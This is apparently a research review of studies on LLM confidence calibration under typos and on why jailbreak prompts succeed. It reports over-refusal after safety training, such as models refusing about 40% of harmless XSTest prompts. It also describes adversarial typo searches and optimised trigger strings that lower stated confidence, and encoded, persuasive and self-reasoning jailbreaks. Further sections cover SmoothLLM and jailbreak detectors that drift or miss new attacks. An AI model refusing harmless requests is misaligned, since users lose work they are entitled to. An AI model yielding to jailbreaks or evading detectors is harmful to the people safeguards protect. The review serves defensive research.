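The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their accuracy was often little better than guessing, yet their stated confidence was typically above 80%. Llama's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated on the same questions, so they contained information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The overconfidence persisted when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse.

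Even token probabilities leave room for choice. If $P(\ell^*)$ is the probability of the chosen letter, a researcher can use it as it stands or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters:

$$\text{raw} = P(\ell^*) \qquad\qquad \text{normalised} = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)}$$

Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters 0.10 between them. The remaining 0.60 goes to words that could open a sentence, such as "The". The raw confidence in "B" is 30%, and the normalised confidence is $0.30/0.40$, or 75%.

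Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, switching between raw and normalised probabilities changed ECE by an average of 0.149. That is as large as the effect of the typos in the invented example, although the model and its answers stayed the same. The median change was only 0.065, because a few very large changes raised the average. The largest was for Mistral on film reviews, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. A typo could plausibly have a similar effect if it makes a model more likely to begin with a comment on the question. The raw confidence would then fall even if the same letter remained far more probable than the others.

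Marking errors can also distort measured calibration. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on a school science test, accuracy appeared to fall by 72% to 88%, because the marking program looked for the answer at the start of the response. Forcing the model to end with an answer letter recovered all of the loss. Such an error would also make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

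Stated confidence can also be missing. With the plainest of the five prompts, Mistral gave a readable confidence figure for only 0.2% of the film reviews, so any ECE calculated from those answers would describe almost none of the model's output.

Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the prompts' wording, order and format but not their spelling, so their results don't show how typos affect calibration. Researchers studying typos could still easily mistake one of these measurement effects for an effect of the typos.

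### Typos chosen to lower confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested how easily changes to a prompt can lower a model's stated confidence. The tests mainly used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 200 questions from each of three sets: medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

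The researchers asked the model for its confidence in four ways. In the direct method, the model gave only an answer and a percentage. In the step-by-step method, it reasoned first. In the multi-step method, it rated its confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the researchers combined the ratings. In the averaging method, it answered three times with some randomness, and the researchers used the most common answer and the average confidence.

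In this experiment, a program searched for typos that lowered the model's stated confidence. In each round, it changed about 10% of the characters in the question by replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, deleting them or swapping them. It kept the new version if the model's confidence fell below its original level and an automatic measure rated the question's meaning as similar. Otherwise it discarded the changes and tried again, for up to 25 rounds. The results show how far typos can lower confidence when they are selected to do so. They provide little evidence about ordinary users' typos, which aren't selected for that effect.

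The counts of changed answers need similar care. The search stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, so each question had up to 25 chances to produce a different answer. The rounds were also severe, since altering 10% of characters gives a five-letter word a 41% chance of containing an error.

The table gives the results of the typo search on TruthfulQA. The last column covers only questions the model answered correctly before the search.

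| Model and method | Average stated confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 87.1% → 80.8% | 25.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 86.7% → 78.9% | 27.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, multi-step | 61.0% → 56.3% | 30.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, averaging | 87.9% → 81.6% | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 94.4% → 93.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
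| GPT-3.5, step by step | 90.3% → 87.2% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step | 69.1% → 55.9% | 72.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5, averaging | 93.5% → 90.0% | 71.5% | 22.7% |

The 100% figure is much less impressive than it looks. The published percentages for Llama's step-by-step answers only fit if the model got 7 of the 200 questions right before the attack. Guessing among four options would give about 50, and the same model got 126 right with the direct method. The program recorded answers it couldn't read as "none of the above", and the most likely explanation for the low score is that it often couldn't find the answer in Llama's longer responses. Some of the answers counted as changed may therefore have differed only in format.

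GPT-3.5's figures are more believable. With the direct method, a third of its right answers became wrong, but its average confidence fell by only one point, even though the search was designed to lower confidence. The stopping rule partly explains the small drop, because once a question's answer changed, the search ran no further rounds that could lower its confidence.

The researchers repeated part of the study with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. To save money, they left out the typo search and used two others, one of which combines typos with word substitutions. Averaged over the question sets and methods, the combined search lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 6.6 points and changed 25.0% of its right answers. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 4.2 points and 13.0%. Newer models may behave differently.

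### Added strings that lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu also adapted a method for finding jailbreak prompts. Their program searched for 20-word strings that lower a model's stated confidence on many questions when placed after its standing instructions. These strings, which they call triggers, have the same form as some jailbreak prompts, but they didn't need to overcome a refusal because the questions were ordinary exam questions.

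For comparison, the researchers added 20 random words related to confidence. This control is important because extra words can change an answer even if no program has optimised them. The table gives averages over the three question sets and four methods.

| Addition to the prompt | Llama: fall in confidence | Llama: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
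|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Optimised sentence | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

Random words changed 45.2% of Llama's right answers but hardly altered its confidence. The optimised words lowered its confidence much more but changed only somewhat more answers. Most of the answer changes in this experiment therefore come from having a jumble of words in the instructions. The highest figure, 100% of right answers changed on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, again rests on very few cases, apparently only 11 originally right answers. Random words alone changed nine of those.

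The optimised sentences began as sentences GPT-4 wrote to encourage low confidence indirectly. They changed few answers in either model but lowered GPT-3.5's confidence more than the jumbled words did, perhaps because GPT-3.5 followed the hint. In a separate test, openly telling the models to be more or less confident shifted their stated confidence a great deal. A fluent instruction can therefore change stated confidence without making the question harder to understand. This could matter for jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play an expert who never doubts himself.

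### Damage that doesn't target confidence

The same paper contains evidence that is closer to the original question, because it uses changes that nobody selected for their effect on confidence. One test took film reviews from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered to fool classifiers, and compared them with the original reviews. The alterations include changes to words and sentences as well as typos. Obadinma and Zhu published average confidence and accuracy for this test. They didn't report its ECE, but the difference between the averages sets a minimum:

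$$\text{ECE} \geq \bigl|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{average accuracy}\,\bigr|$$

ECE can be larger than this minimum because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another cancel out in the averages.

With the direct method, Llama's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 42.0%, while its confidence fell only from 74.0% to 71.0%. Its ECE was therefore at least 0.12 on the original reviews and at least 0.29 on the altered ones. This closely resembles the invented example, although ECE may not have risen by the difference between these two minimums.

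GPT-3.5, by contrast, went from underconfident by 7.3 points to overconfident by 4.1, as its average accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3% and its average confidence from 92.7% to 90.4%. The gap between the two averages therefore shrank. The perfect score on the original reviews may mean that the comparison left out reviews the model had misclassified, which would exaggerate the fall in accuracy. In both models, though, confidence fell much less than accuracy.

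In a more drastic test, the researchers removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The models' answers changed more often as more words were removed. But their average confidence fluctuated without a clear pattern and stayed within 15% of its original level, even when most of the question was gone. A person who saw only a few words of a question would presumably be much less sure of the answer.

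SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreak prompts, provides a rough test of random character errors. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and combines the responses. Obadinma and Zhu also ran it on prompts without triggers. In each of the nine combinations of question set and method, Llama's stated confidence changed on at least 71% of the questions. Average confidence fell in five combinations, by up to 11.4 points, and rose in four, by up to 14.4. If confidence reliably reflected the difficulty of reading damaged text, it should have fallen in nearly all of them. The published results don't include accuracy for these prompts, so they don't show whether calibration got worse.

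### Averaging over paraphrases

If confidence depends too much on how a question is worded, asking the question in several ways may help. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this with 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected several answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers disagreed, rather than by asking the models how confident they were.

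The comparison fixed the number of answers at 12. A model could answer one version of the question 12 times or, for example, six paraphrases twice each. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and test | One version, 12 answers | Six paraphrases, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
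| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 7B base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Paraphrasing raised AUROC by three to five points for GPT-3.5 and Llama's chat version, but barely changed it for Llama's base version. It didn't reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy. Cox and colleagues describe the improvement as better calibration, but AUROC only measures whether uncertain answers are wrong more often. Their results don't show whether answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which ECE would test.

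To see how much the wording matters, the researchers embedded the answers as vectors and split their variance into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within each wording} + \text{variance between wordings}$$

With two wordings and six answers to each, random sampling alone would put about 16.7% of the variance between wordings. On Natural Questions the share was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model, so both reacted to the wording as well as the meaning, the chat model more strongly. Cox and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may tie a model too closely to particular phrasings. That would fit the narrower range of text in those later stages, but one pair of models from 2023 is weak evidence.

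They didn't test misspelt questions. Paraphrasing could help when a typo produces a non-word, since the paraphrase may correct it. It is less likely to help when the typo produces another real word, as when a visitor types "When does the team arrive?" but means the tram. The paraphrases would all be about the team, so the answers could agree, which would make the measured uncertainty low.

### Direct measurements

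Decision models, a new kind of system that several companies released in September and October 2026, return probabilities for a fixed set of options and write no text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited five open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. At a 20% character typo rate, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.030, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

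The confidence interval for that rise includes zero, so the typos may not have changed ECE. If the model had been overconfident in every group and its confidence had stayed the same, ECE would have risen by the full 0.10. The measured rise was smaller, so either the model's confidence also fell on the mistyped text or it had been underconfident on some of the clean text.

ECE is also hard to measure with few answers, because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average, compared with about three points for 100 answers. Delaunay used 300 examples per data set, spread over several groups, so a true change of 0.030 would be difficult to detect.

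Four of the five decision models return a "confidence" figure, a name that can be misleading. The figure is calculated as $1 - H(p)/\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. In one medical example, the model gave "immediate" treatment a probability of 0.896, but the reported confidence was 0.632. A hospital that read this as a 63% chance of being right would misunderstand it, even if the underlying probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

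*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested decision models with both random and deliberately chosen typos. On clean Portuguese text, a fine-tuned model called Laya was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than Jev, the first commercial decision model. On noisy text in Portuguese and English, Laya ranged from 0.5 points ahead of Jev to 2.7 points behind. A search for damaging typos also changed decisions Laya had made confidently, sometimes with a single typo. Like the other searches, this one shows that high confidence on clean text doesn't guarantee a stable decision, but it doesn't show how often accidental typos change one.

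The best evidence with real human typos comes from a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) added human typos to 400 GSM8K problems, changing 15.9% of the words but none of the numerals. The AUROC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones by their confidence fell from 0.666 to 0.633 with these typos, and to 0.575 with artificial letter swaps at a comparable rate. The model also solved only 37% of the problems with letter swaps, compared with 76.5% of those with human typos.

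A separate predictor that used the model's internal representations reached an AUROC of 0.781 on the problems with human typos, so those representations held information about which answers were wrong that the model's ordinary confidence didn't reflect. Similarly, Llama's token probabilities on MMLU-Pro were much better calibrated than its stated confidence. Neither result shows how typos change a current chatbot's ECE. Measuring that would take a large set of questions in clean and mistyped versions, with accuracy, token probabilities and stated confidence recorded for each.

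For jailbreak prompts, even indirect evidence is scarce. Nikolić and colleagues and the Anthropic team scored models' answers under jailbreak prompts as right or wrong, but ECE also requires the models' confidence. Their method of asking harmless questions with known answers would work for calibration too if they also asked the model how confident it was, as a percentage. A model that struggles to decode a question might report lower confidence, while one playing a self-assured character might report high confidence however little it knows. Token probabilities would be awkward to use when the reply is encoded, because the answer may be spread over many tokens instead of a single letter.

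## Whether unfamiliar input explains the failures

Unfamiliar input explains some failures well, such as when a model answers a harmful request written in an encoding that it can read but that its safety training didn't cover. It partly explains why typos make models less accurate. It explains little about why models fail on jailbreak prompts that use persuasion in ordinary English, typos that change a number, or strings that a program found by testing thousands of candidates.

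The case for unfamiliarity as the cause has three steps:

1. Prompts with typos and jailbreak prompts are rare in the relevant training data.
2. What a model learned from that data works less reliably as inputs get rarer.
3. Rarity therefore causes the wrong answers and missing refusals.

Even if such prompts are rare and models do worse on rare inputs, rarity might not cause the failures, since a typo also removes or changes letters. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change either a prompt's familiarity or its other properties, but not both.

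### How rare the prompts are

Typos are common in web text and therefore in pretraining data, although most individual misspellings are rare. Typos may be rarer in instruction tuning data, which Zhao and colleagues think favours clean prompts, and in safety training data, which developers seldom publish. The claim that typos are rare is therefore weakest for pretraining, where models learn most of what they know about reading.

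*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes jailbreak prompts as out-of-distribution samples and benign prompts as matching the training data. Its evidence is that three older open models, each with 7 billion parameters, usually gave the first token of their reply a lower probability after a jailbreak prompt than after a benign one.

This difference may help detect jailbreak prompts, but it doesn't show that they are rare in the training data. Suppose a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, and the model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 45% each. Its confidence in the first token would be low even if its training data contained many similar prompts.

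Only some jailbreak prompts are plainly unusual. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines scores that use a model's internal vectors to rate how harmful a prompt is. In one test, the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, and the scores separated them from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how evenly a text uses its characters, which needs no language model, reached at least 0.997. On unencoded prompts, the same measure scored 0.513, barely better than guessing. A detector can therefore do very well in such a test by detecting encoding rather than harm.

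Refusal can also fail without an unusual prompt. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning tasks sometimes reasoned their way past their own refusals, without any adversarial prompting. Only the training had changed, so the prompts were no rarer than before. As with the Qwen3 models, one could argue that the reasoning itself is the unfamiliar text. A small amount of safety training with reasoning largely fixed the problem, which fits both that argument and the simpler explanation that the reasoning training had made the models more compliant.

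### Whether rarer inputs do more damage

Models perform better with realistic typos than with random ones, as expected if unfamiliar input causes the failures, but those experiments also varied which letters the typos affected. The tests of jailbreak prompts on Claude models are evidence against this explanation, because perplexity didn't detectably predict the loss of accuracy once the researchers controlled for prompt length.

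Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested damaged inputs on a model whose training data they knew completely. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on about 39,000 error-free number sequences, such as 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. They then damaged between 10% and 90% of the numbers in new sequences and had the model predict the next number. With 40% of the numbers damaged, the model still got about half the answers right.

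Training included no damaged sequences, so unfamiliarity alone did not make the model fail. This is probably because the undamaged numbers still gave it enough information. If a sequence rises in equal steps, a few intact numbers are enough to work out the rule, and the rest are redundant.

In the same paper, Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of five instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A classifier could tell damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC between about 0.96 and 1.00), but predicting which damaged prompts would lead to wrong answers was much harder (average AUROC 0.78). Part of that second score may reflect the amount of damage, because the researchers pooled lightly and heavily damaged prompts. A prompt can therefore produce clearly abnormal internal vectors without causing an error.

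One result does link distance with failure. In the small model, Garg and Beck compared the vector at the end of each damaged sequence with the vector for its clean version. Among equally damaged sequences, those whose vectors stayed closer to the clean version were more likely to get a right answer, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. But because this distance is measured from the clean version of the same sequence, not from the training data, it may reflect how much of the question the model has lost rather than how unfamiliar the question is.

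Naturally written prompts avoid this problem because nobody has removed anything from them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses perplexity and three other measures to estimate the shift between sets of natural prompts in 192 settings. Such comparisons test the effect of rarity better than damaged text does, if the sets are equally difficult.

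### Lost letters and lost meaning

The Korean study of typos offers a way to compare unfamiliarity and lost information as explanations for the failures. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* tests four models with 2.4 to 8 billion parameters on 35,030 exam questions. The researchers either altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question, using one kind of error at a time, or removed 5% to 25% of the spaces. They also trained a classifier to recognise mistyped questions from the model's internal vectors, and tested it on a kind of error absent from its training data.

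The table averages their results over the four models. A higher detection score means the error leaves a clearer mark inside the model, which is a rough sign of how abnormal the error looks.

| Error | Points of accuracy lost | Detection score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Space removed | 0.2 | not tested |
| Letter repeated | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| Neighbouring letter typed | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| Final consonant of a syllable dropped | 3.8 | 0.89 |
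| Letters swapped within a syllable | 4.2 | 0.98 |

Dropping a final consonant reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as repeating a letter, although it was harder to detect. If rarity alone explained the failures, repeating a letter would have reduced accuracy more. Dropping the consonant always leaves a well-formed syllable, so the text looks normal but may have a different meaning. Repeating a letter adds a stray character but keeps all the original letters.

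Swapped letters are better evidence for the distribution-shift explanation. Swapping removes no letters, yet it did the most damage and was the easiest error to detect. Splitting correctly spelt words into unusual tokens also lowers accuracy in some models, even though the letters stay the same. Unfamiliar text can therefore do harm by itself, so distribution shift explains part of the effect of typos, but not all of it.

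*Textraction* (2026) comes closer to holding unfamiliarity constant. It tests a system that picks a sound out of a recording according to a written prompt. In one task, the prompt specifies which sound to keep or remove. In another task, cleaning up a recording, the prompt describes the same target every time, so the system hardly needs to read it. The researchers misspelt every descriptive word in both kinds of prompt.

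The typos lowered the quality of the extracted sound by 10.0 to 12.3 decibels, and in 36.0% of cases the system produced the part of the recording the user didn't want. On the clean-up task, typos in every descriptive word lowered quality by only about 2 decibels. The misspellings were similar in both tasks, but they did much more damage when the words held information the system needed.

### A right answer in the wrong form

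If a prompt's rarity causes an error, the error should persist as long as the prompt stays equally rare. Yao and colleagues tested a remedy that mainly changes the output. They added noise to the prompts, mostly irregular spacing such as an extra space after "Answer:". They then restricted small models to a list of permitted answer tokens and named the permitted answers in the prompt.

On a commonsense test with five options per question, the noise lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.1% to 34.3% and Gemma 3 1B's from 43.0% to zero. Both remedies together raised Llama's accuracy to 56.1% and Gemma's to just over 40%. Naming the permitted answers in the prompt helped little without the restriction.

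Gemma scored zero, but picking options at random would score about 20%, so the model must have been failing to produce answers in the form that the marking program accepted. An extra space may well be unfamiliar, but here it mostly damaged the form of the answer, not the model's knowledge.

The recovery is less convincing on MMLU-Pro, where both remedies raised Gemma's score from zero to 14.7%. That is not far above the 10% it could get by guessing, since each question has ten options.

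### Competing objectives, decoding and selection

When Wei and colleagues reversed the style rules in their prompt, it stayed about as odd but no longer got GPT-4 to answer. This is the simplest evidence that competing objectives matter separately from rarity. Recent research on safety training still relies on their two explanations for why jailbreak prompts work. For example, *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) cites both.

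Fluent jailbreak prompts are harder to explain by distribution shift, because logical appeals in plain English raised compliance far more than misspellings did. These appeals may be unfamiliar to models because they are rare in safety training data, but that is only a guess.

Difficulty with decoding is a more direct explanation than unfamiliarity for wrong answers to encoded questions, since the Claude models that were better at decoding lost less accuracy. A model that uses much of its reasoning to decode a question also has more chances to make a mistake before it starts on the answer. Familiarity could still contribute, because the newer models may have seen more encoded text in training.

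Unfamiliar input also doesn't easily explain why similarly trained models fail on different prompts. If two models learned from the same data, a jailbreak prompt is equally rare for both, so its rarity can't explain why it works on only one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports such differences. In one comparison of twelve models, only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model.

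The 4.7% figure exaggerates the disagreement if most of the prompts rarely worked on any model. The paper therefore counts how often a prompt that works reliably on one model also works reliably on another. Such overlap was more common between models with the same base model, although the researchers caution that the difference is uncertain. Shared training seems to matter, but chance differences between training runs also affect which prompts succeed.

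Because chance affects which prompts work, anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the successful ones has an advantage, even if those prompts are no rarer than the ones that failed.

### Correcting the spelling first

If unfamiliar spelling causes errors, correcting it before the prompt reaches the model should help. Correction helped when Pruthi and colleagues placed a word-recognition model in front of BERT, an older system. The Korean study used KoGEC, a program that corrects Korean grammar and spelling, to test the same idea on current small models. It also tested step-by-step reasoning without correction. The table averages accuracy over the four kinds of letter error.

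| Model | Clean | Mistyped | Mistyped, then corrected | Clean, with reasoning | Mistyped, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 45.2% | 42.1% |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2% | 43.4% | 43.2% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 57.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 53.7% | 48.5% |

Correction lowered accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and error, though usually by less than a point. KoGEC repaired some simple errors but left others alone because the mistyped syllables were valid Korean. It also rewrote some badly damaged questions into fluent sentences with a different meaning. In one case, it changed a question about accounting information into one about information.

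This is weak evidence against the shift account, because KoGEC often failed to restore the original text. A perfect corrector would return accuracy to its level on clean text whatever the cause of the failures, since the model would receive the clean question. The fluent but wrong corrections are more informative, because they show that familiar-looking text doesn't help a model if the correction has removed the subject of the question.

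Warning the models that a question might contain typos didn't reliably help. On a Korean mathematics test, the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean problems from 34.0% to 18.0%.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on mistyped questions for every model, but it also helped on clean ones. The gap between the two grew for three of the four models, including Qwen3-4B, where it rose from 3.3 points to 5.2. Reasoning therefore improves these models' exam performance more than their robustness to typos.

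The researchers also used their classifier to apply reasoning only when a question looked mistyped, which shortened the output by about 37% compared with reasoning every time. To test the classifier's choices, they compared them with a random selection of the same size, using 7,311 questions that every model answered correctly without typos. At the highest typo rate, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher with the classifier's choices, so reasoning does help models answer some mistyped questions correctly.

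### Training on noisy text

Training a model on damaged text tests the shift account more directly, because it makes such text familiar without restoring the information missing from any particular prompt. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned four base models on 122,806 instructions and responses. They made versions of the data with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions altered. They used six kinds of alteration equally often, including deleting, shuffling and replacing words. Only one of the six added typos, misspelling a quarter of the words in an instruction.

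The next table compares the MMLU accuracy of models tuned on clean instructions with that of models tuned on altered ones. It lists results for clean test instructions first, then for altered ones.

| Model | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% → 68.9% | 74.3% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% → 60.7% | 66.0% → 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% → 71.4% | 78.6% → 72.8% |

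Noisy training did not lower accuracy on clean instructions in these three models, but it barely reduced the accuracy drop caused by altered instructions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the drop shrank from 6.7 points to 5.8. Qwen2.5 72B gained only 0.1 points on altered instructions. Because the scores combine all six alterations, they don't show how much the training helped with typos alone.

These small gains fit the explanation that altering instructions mainly removes information. A model cannot learn from training which word an experimenter deleted. In one example, the largest Llama model, tuned entirely on altered instructions, correctly answered a question about adjective order despite misspellings, but got similar questions wrong when the researchers had deleted or replaced an important word.

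One result from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fits the distribution-shift explanation better. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.9% with altered instructions. Tuning on clean instructions lowered this to 50.6%, while tuning on altered ones lowered it only to 53.8%. Clean tuning seems to have made this model worse at handling altered instructions, but it didn't have that effect on the other three models.

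The study's GSM8K scores most likely count correct answers only among the altered problems but divide by the total number of problems. Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on clean instructions, has a reported score of 12.6% when a quarter of the problems are altered and 44.6% when all are. If so, the model solved about 50% of the altered problems in the first case and 45% in the second.

Noise training had a much larger effect on Garg and Beck's small model. After they fine-tuned it on sequences with half of the numbers damaged, its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 90% of the numbers were damaged, compared with 40% before. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, falling from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training with heavier noise lowered clean accuracy more, to 92.2% with 70% of the numbers damaged and 60.0% with 90% damaged.

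The difference between the two studies is roughly what the shift account predicts. The small model had never been trained on damaged sequences, so it had a lot to learn from them, while large language models have already been trained on a great deal of messy text. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on damaged prompts, it generally became more robust, but the gains depended on the task and no single amount of noise was best.

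### Broader safety training

Adding examples of a jailbreak to the safety data can stop that jailbreak. This apparently happened with role play in Claude v1.3, but the model remained vulnerable to other methods. A broader approach is to train the model on the rules behind its refusals, so that it doesn't need an example in every format.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) trains models on their own responses to prompts that include a written safety policy. On Fortress, a difficult jailbreak benchmark, this reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 45.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. The improvement is consistent with the original safety training having been too narrow. But the new training may also have strengthened refusal relative to following instructions, which would help even if the prompts were already familiar.

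*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) examines what models learn from ordinary safety training by switching off neurons important for reasoning. The model reasoned much worse, but its refusals were largely unaffected. The paper concludes that current safety training is often superficial and proposes training models to reason about why a request is harmful. If a model refuses because of surface features, changing a request's format could easily remove the features it learned to recognise.

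Training on reasoning has not completely closed the gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spreads the parts of a harmful aim through a long text, so the model has to put them together. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model behaved safely every time they only had to find the harmful aim in the text, but were less reliable when they had to infer it. This fits the distribution-shift explanation if their training included no inferred aims, but the models may also have failed to make the inference.

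The same training made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The original model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the two safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. The effect was smaller in PolicyAlign's comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples reduced Qwen2.5 7B's compliance with harmless requests that look unsafe from 94.4% to 81.6%, and PolicyAlign reportedly reduced it less.

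A model can be made safer without refusing more harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) compares two ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model complied with 81.0% of harmless requests under the first method and 80.0% under the second, but its reasoning contained unsafe material in 7.6% of cases under the first and 24.8% under the second.

### Adding random errors on purpose

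SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, suggests that unfamiliarity is not what defeats refusal. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, and its main targets were strings of odd characters that a program had found by searching for ones that stop a model from refusing. The defence works because the random changes tend to break these attacks, although they also make the prompts even less familiar. If unfamiliarity were what defeated refusal, the changes should strengthen the attacks or leave them unchanged.

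Selection explains this well. A search finds a particular string, and its neighbours usually don't work. Suppose a string fails if any of 20 crucial characters changes, and SmoothLLM changes 10% of all characters. The string survives in a given copy with a probability of

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If the defence makes ten copies and goes by the majority, the attack needs to survive in at least six. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. (These numbers are invented to show the principle.)

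The defence also damages ordinary questions, so accuracy falls for much the same reasons as with typos. Running several copies takes more computing time. A persuasive argument in fluent English doesn't depend on exact characters, so random typos may leave it intact. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits how defences that act on the prompt handle semantic attacks, which rely on meaning in this way.

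### Detectors that go out of date

Some of the clearest evidence for distribution shift comes from programs that detect jailbreak prompts. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's data to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the following nine months.

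As the prompts changed, the share of jailbreak prompts that the unchanged detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers then retrained it every week, using its own decisions from the previous week instead of human labels. The next table shows the share of jailbreak prompts caught over the whole test period when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign prompts.

| Training | Jailbreak prompts caught |
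|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

The detector's performance fell as prompts became less familiar and recovered when it was retrained on newer ones. This is close to an ideal test of whether unfamiliar input explains the failures, because retraining mainly added recent prompts. The result is direct evidence about detectors but only indirect evidence about chatbots, which have to answer prompts as well as classify them.

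The drift in this data was also fairly gentle. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from only 76 wrappers on one website. The researchers drew these wrappers at random, weighted by popularity, and combined them with different harmful requests, so a wrapper that appeared one week could easily return the next. The detector's own labels were therefore mostly right, which this kind of retraining needs.

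Retraining a jailbreak detector with its own labels worked less well when Piet and colleagues started with only one week of human labels. With 0.3% false alarms allowed, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 99.8% when it was retrained weekly with human labels. At that false alarm rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 3,000 of them.

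Changes in harmless prompts can also make a detector less reliable. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* set a threshold that a fixed share of harmless prompts would exceed. When the harmless prompts came from a different source, the detector caught only 3% of one set of jailbreak prompts, while the best threshold for the new data would have caught 25%. Shift can therefore make a threshold much less effective even when the detector's score still ranks prompts about as well as before.

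After retraining on familiar attacks, the detector still missed most successful attacks of new kinds. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated search methods absent from its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

They also built a monitor that does not rely on how a prompt looks. It separates the wrapper from the request, puts ten known harmful requests into the wrapper and counts how many kinds of harmful response a model gives. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. On the main data, it was less accurate than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreak prompts that had produced harmful responses, with a 1% false alarm rate.
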